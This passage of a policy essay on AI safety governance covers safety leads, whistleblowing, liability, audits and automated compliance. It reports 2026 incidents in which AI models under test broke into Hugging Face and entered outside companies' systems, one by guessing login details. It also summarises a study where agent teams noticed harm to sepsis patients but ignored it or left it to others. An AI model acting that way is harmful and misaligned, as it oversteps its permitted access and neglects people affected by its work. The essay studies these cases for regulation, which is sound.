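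OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is an example of a decision such a disclosure might cover. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably, but released it anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena argues that better science alone won't settle whether this was acceptable, because people also have to decide how much risk to accept. If OpenAI had to label the release as a choice about risk, its engineers might feel freer to object than if it looked like a technical finding.

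However, staff might assume that any decision not on the list was purely technical. Companies might also cite the same vague principle at every stage, so the Office would need people who can recognise an empty answer.

### A named person with authority

A company can explain a decision at length without making any individual answer for it. Naming a responsible officer solves this, but everyone else may then take less care, and an officer without real power can end up in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

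Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of arrangement in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

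Nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients used to score the program, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the treatment goal. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even if the program discharged the other 73, the average cost would be $1,445, which was over the cost goal. The agents therefore had to decide how many patients with sepsis to miss to save money.

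Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager gave each coder one part of the program. Teams built less safe programs than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did, though with two of the five models the gap was five points or less.

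Another AI model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. Some noticed harm but ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. The table shows how much better other arrangements did than an ordinary team, averaged across models, and how much of the difference remained after Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for the three behaviours.

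| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | After adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The manager made one of the coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Most of the lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that the lead helped by making sure somebody tested and repaired the program. The safety document, in which the manager set out safety requirements before dividing up the work, had little effect on testing or repair. Srinivasan and colleagues think it made the coders more cautious within their own parts of the program.

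In this task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. Neither did requiring coders to refer concerns to the manager or having agents review each other's work. A safety lead alone was unreliable with two of the models, and only the combination of a lead and a document worked consistently. The combination also worked best in another task, recommending news articles, but diffusion of responsibility explained those results less clearly.

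These teams were made up of AI agents, which have no careers to protect and don't resent a colleague's promotion to safety lead. They are also trained to stay within their instructions, so giving one of them an explicit task may matter more than it would for a person. All the models came from Anthropic, which also supported the research. The annotations recorded only whether *any* agent tested the program, so it's impossible to tell from them whether the other coders became less watchful once there was a lead.

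The results suggest testing whether a safety lead helps human teams because of the title or because of the authority to repair other people's work. A safety lead who can only click "approve" has the title but much less power than the AI lead had.

### The right to stop and the right to report

Other people need a way to act when the safety lead is absent or wrong, such as a right to stop work. The crews on Tartan and Claymore apparently lacked that right.

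American workplace law protects workers in some circumstances if they refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. That does little for AI engineers, because the tasks they might refuse would endanger other people rather than themselves. They would need a right to refuse that covers harm to others.

A right to stop everything may also be too drastic when an engineer has only a hunch. In Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, a team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they can't solve the problem in time. An AI company could let any engineer start a two-day review of a worrying result, which would delay the release only if nobody could explain it. The company would have to expect many false alarms and not punish the engineers who raise them, because engineers will stop asking for reviews if the first person to be wrong suffers for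 it.

Whistleblower protection is for cases where the company won't listen to its employees, who often know things that outsiders don't. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees had exposed more of them than auditors or the stock-market regulator had. But fraud breaks a known rule. A law that protects only reports of violations, as California's does for most staff, leaves out warnings about dangers that no rule covers, which depend most on initiative.

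Engineers who are protected from dismissal also need someone competent to report to. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Two others are the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt a model's release. Without that power, an official who believed a whistleblower might be able to do little more than ask the company to reconsider.

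### Liability where the written rule ends

All these duties still depend on someone having written them down. Liability for negligence goes further, because a court can ask whether a company took reasonable care even if no rule told it what to do. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite an American case from 1932 about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats did not have one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at risk without one.

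The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the comparison as a formula. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose investigating the "audit" scores would delay a release at a cost of $5 million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the scores conceal a fault that would cause $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10 million and the company should investigate. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 million and the formula does not require a delay.

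Nobody could estimate such a probability precisely, so court decisions would be hard to predict. But a company that had to think this way would at least discuss what the scores might mean, which it has no reason to do if it only has to complete a checklist. Kierans and colleagues add that voluntary standards can already influence what American courts consider reasonable.

Liability can also discourage people from learning about risks. A worried email may become evidence in court, so lawyers may advise staff to write less. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. They argue that good records should protect careful companies, and point to a study in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that documented good governance could reduce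 a nuclear operator's liability. This protection would encourage openness only if engineers and their managers believed they could rely on it.

The threat of liability has a limited effect for the worst disasters, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Liability also falls on the company, as California's fines do, and may hardly affect the engineer.

### Audits and who pays for them

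Courts usually become involved after harm has occurred, but auditors can ask questions beforehand. An auditor who picks a strange result from the test logs and asks who looked at it and what they did next gives staff a reason to investigate results that no rule mentions. If the auditor only compares the company's records with its framework, the audit will encourage neat records instead.

Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was really higher. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their work (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories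 reduced their pollution.

An AI auditor has a harder job, because no instrument measures whether a safety framework is adequate. A law such as Illinois's can require an independent audit every year, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor could still prefer one who rarely asks difficult questions.

### When models under test entered real companies' systems

The incidents of 2026 tested whether duties apply beyond the situations legislators had in mind. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google then disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies, partly by guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

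The EU AI Act focuses on products that companies place on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a product is placed on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". A separate provision exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Lawyers disagree about whether these exemptions cover a test that was meant to stay inside a simulation but reached a real company.

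A company could argue that it was still doing research and never meant to test anything in the real world, citing the Act's definition of real-world testing, which refers to deliberately gathering data outside a laboratory. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties apply throughout a model's life, starting with its large pretraining run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

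The question is hardest for models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI found that such a model had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but might not have to report the next one. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident, but according to Soares it failed to file a required report on an earlier escape in May.

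The AI Office has acted as if the Act applies. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews, cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Formal investigations could begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

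A broad exemption would leave a gap in enforcement, and it may also make staff less careful with tests if they learn that safety duties begin at release. Yet a test of hacking ability is one of the more dangerous things a company does with a model. Under a very narrow exemption, a university group might need a compliance department to run a harmless experiment. A legislature could avoid both problems by basing the duty on what a test could reach, such as the open internet, instead of on whether the model is for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

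Liability law has gaps here too. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it didn't want an escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. Only the second approach rewards the engineer who checks the network settings before a test. The directive also compensates only individuals, so it would not help a company whose systems a model had entered. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes new calls to replace it.

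How companies and officials describe such incidents can also affect who has to answer for them. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects to the common claim that a model "went rogue" because it reports "a gap in human judgment as an act of the machine". People chose the model's training data, its tools and the limits it crossed. Singhal calls this the mirror image of a moral crumple zone, since the machine takes the blame instead of the people behind it.

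Singhal accepts that the laws also impose duties on developers, so blame falls on the model more in people's explanations than in law. Incident reports could still address the criticism by recording who configured the test, who approved its connection to the internet, and whether anyone had raised a doubt. Anthropic said that in its cases a misconfiguration had connected supposedly simulated tests to the internet. An investigator who asked only why the model behaved badly might never find out why nobody had noticed the connection.

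### The objection from unpredictability

The House of Commons committee suggests that Britain consider a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, alongside more targeted rules. Such a duty would cover dangers Parliament had not thought of, but companies could not know in advance exactly what it required. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) makes the related complaint that the AI Act creates a less stable environment by serving as a space for perpetual experiment.

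Unpredictability is partly a problem of fairness. If a court decides after an accident that a company should have run a forty-first test, the company may reasonably reply that nobody told it to. Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Open-ended duties may also favour large companies, which can pay lawyers to predict what a court will do. A small company may instead abandon a useful product or copy a larger competitor's procedures without understanding them.

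This objection is weaker for frontier developers than for most businesses, because SB 53's main duties apply only to large companies, which can afford legal advice. Detailed rules can also favour large companies, since each form takes about as long to complete at a small company as at a large one. But even a rich company may respond to uncertainty by giving lawyers more say over what engineers write and investigate, and its staff might then think more about defending decisions than about making good ones.

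Legislators could make an open-ended duty more predictable by adding a few specific rules. A company that followed the rules would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, unless it knew or should have known of a danger they didn't cover. The safety lead who read the engineer's note about the "audit" folder would lose this protection. The test has to include "should have known" because managers might otherwise avoid hearing bad news to keep the protection.

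### If AI systems do the compliance work

The cost of complying with rules may fall sharply as AI systems take over the work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future systems to run safety evaluations, compile reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. O'Keefe and Frazier usually take opposite sides on whether to regulate AI, but they agree that automation would make the choice less stark.

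Compliance is expensive now. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an official estimate that companies would initially spend about $55 billion to comply with California's consumer privacy law. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a new AI regulation would take effect only once AI tools could do most of the compliance work. This would reduce both the risk of regulating too early and large companies' advantage over small ones.

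The working paper is mainly about cost, but automation could also change how much people think. If it saved the engineer an afternoon of filling in forms, she might spend that time investigating the strange scores, or her employer might take the saving as a reason to employ fewer people. The outcome would depend on whether anyone had a duty to use the time for safety.

People can also learn from work that looks like paperwork. Anthropic's staff discovered the biggest weaknesses in their ASL-3 safeguards by assembling the report on them. They might have learned much less from reading a fluent summary written by an AI system. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, the human testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that the automated check missed. People who rely on software for routine compliance may be similarly unprepared for the cases it gets wrong.

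A company might use the same model to help build a system and to check it. Singhal notes that all copies of a model share its defects, so one flaw can appear everywhere at once. A model that missed a danger while writing a program could easily miss it again while writing the safety report.

Automatability triggers could also influence which rules legislators choose. Checking that a company ran a test is easier to automate than judging whether the test still made sense, so duties that require judgement might take effect last. O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that proper use of compliance software could count as evidence of compliance. That would reward good tools, but it could also give staff a new way to excuse themselves by saying they followed the procedure.

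Companies could automate the collection of records but leave some explanations to people. For example, the safety lead could write down the main reasons for and against a release before seeing the software's draft, as a doctor might make a diagnosis before looking at the AI's.

### What regulators still have to decide

Regulators will settle much of this through practical decisions. In their Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce some of that evidence, and California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort information about incidents.

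More detailed frameworks would make it easier to tell when a company had broken a promise, but they could also encourage companies to promise less and staff to treat the framework as complete. California could instead ask companies to detail how they deal with surprises, such as who receives an unexplained test result and how soon they must reply. Companies can describe these procedures precisely without knowing what the surprise will be.

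How officials sort incident reports will affect whether people keep sending useful ones. If officials respond only to incidents that caused serious harm, companies will conclude that near misses don't matter. If they investigate every minor fault, companies will have a reason to interpret the definition of an incident narrowly. Officials will therefore need enough technical knowledge to recognise a minor event that points to a larger problem.

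People with that knowledge are in demand. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Singer and colleagues say that California will also have to improve its ability to evaluate models and prepare for the possibility that AI systems fully automate AI research. If that happens, there might be no engineer looking at the test scores, and a rule that relies on an engineer to speak up would need rewriting.
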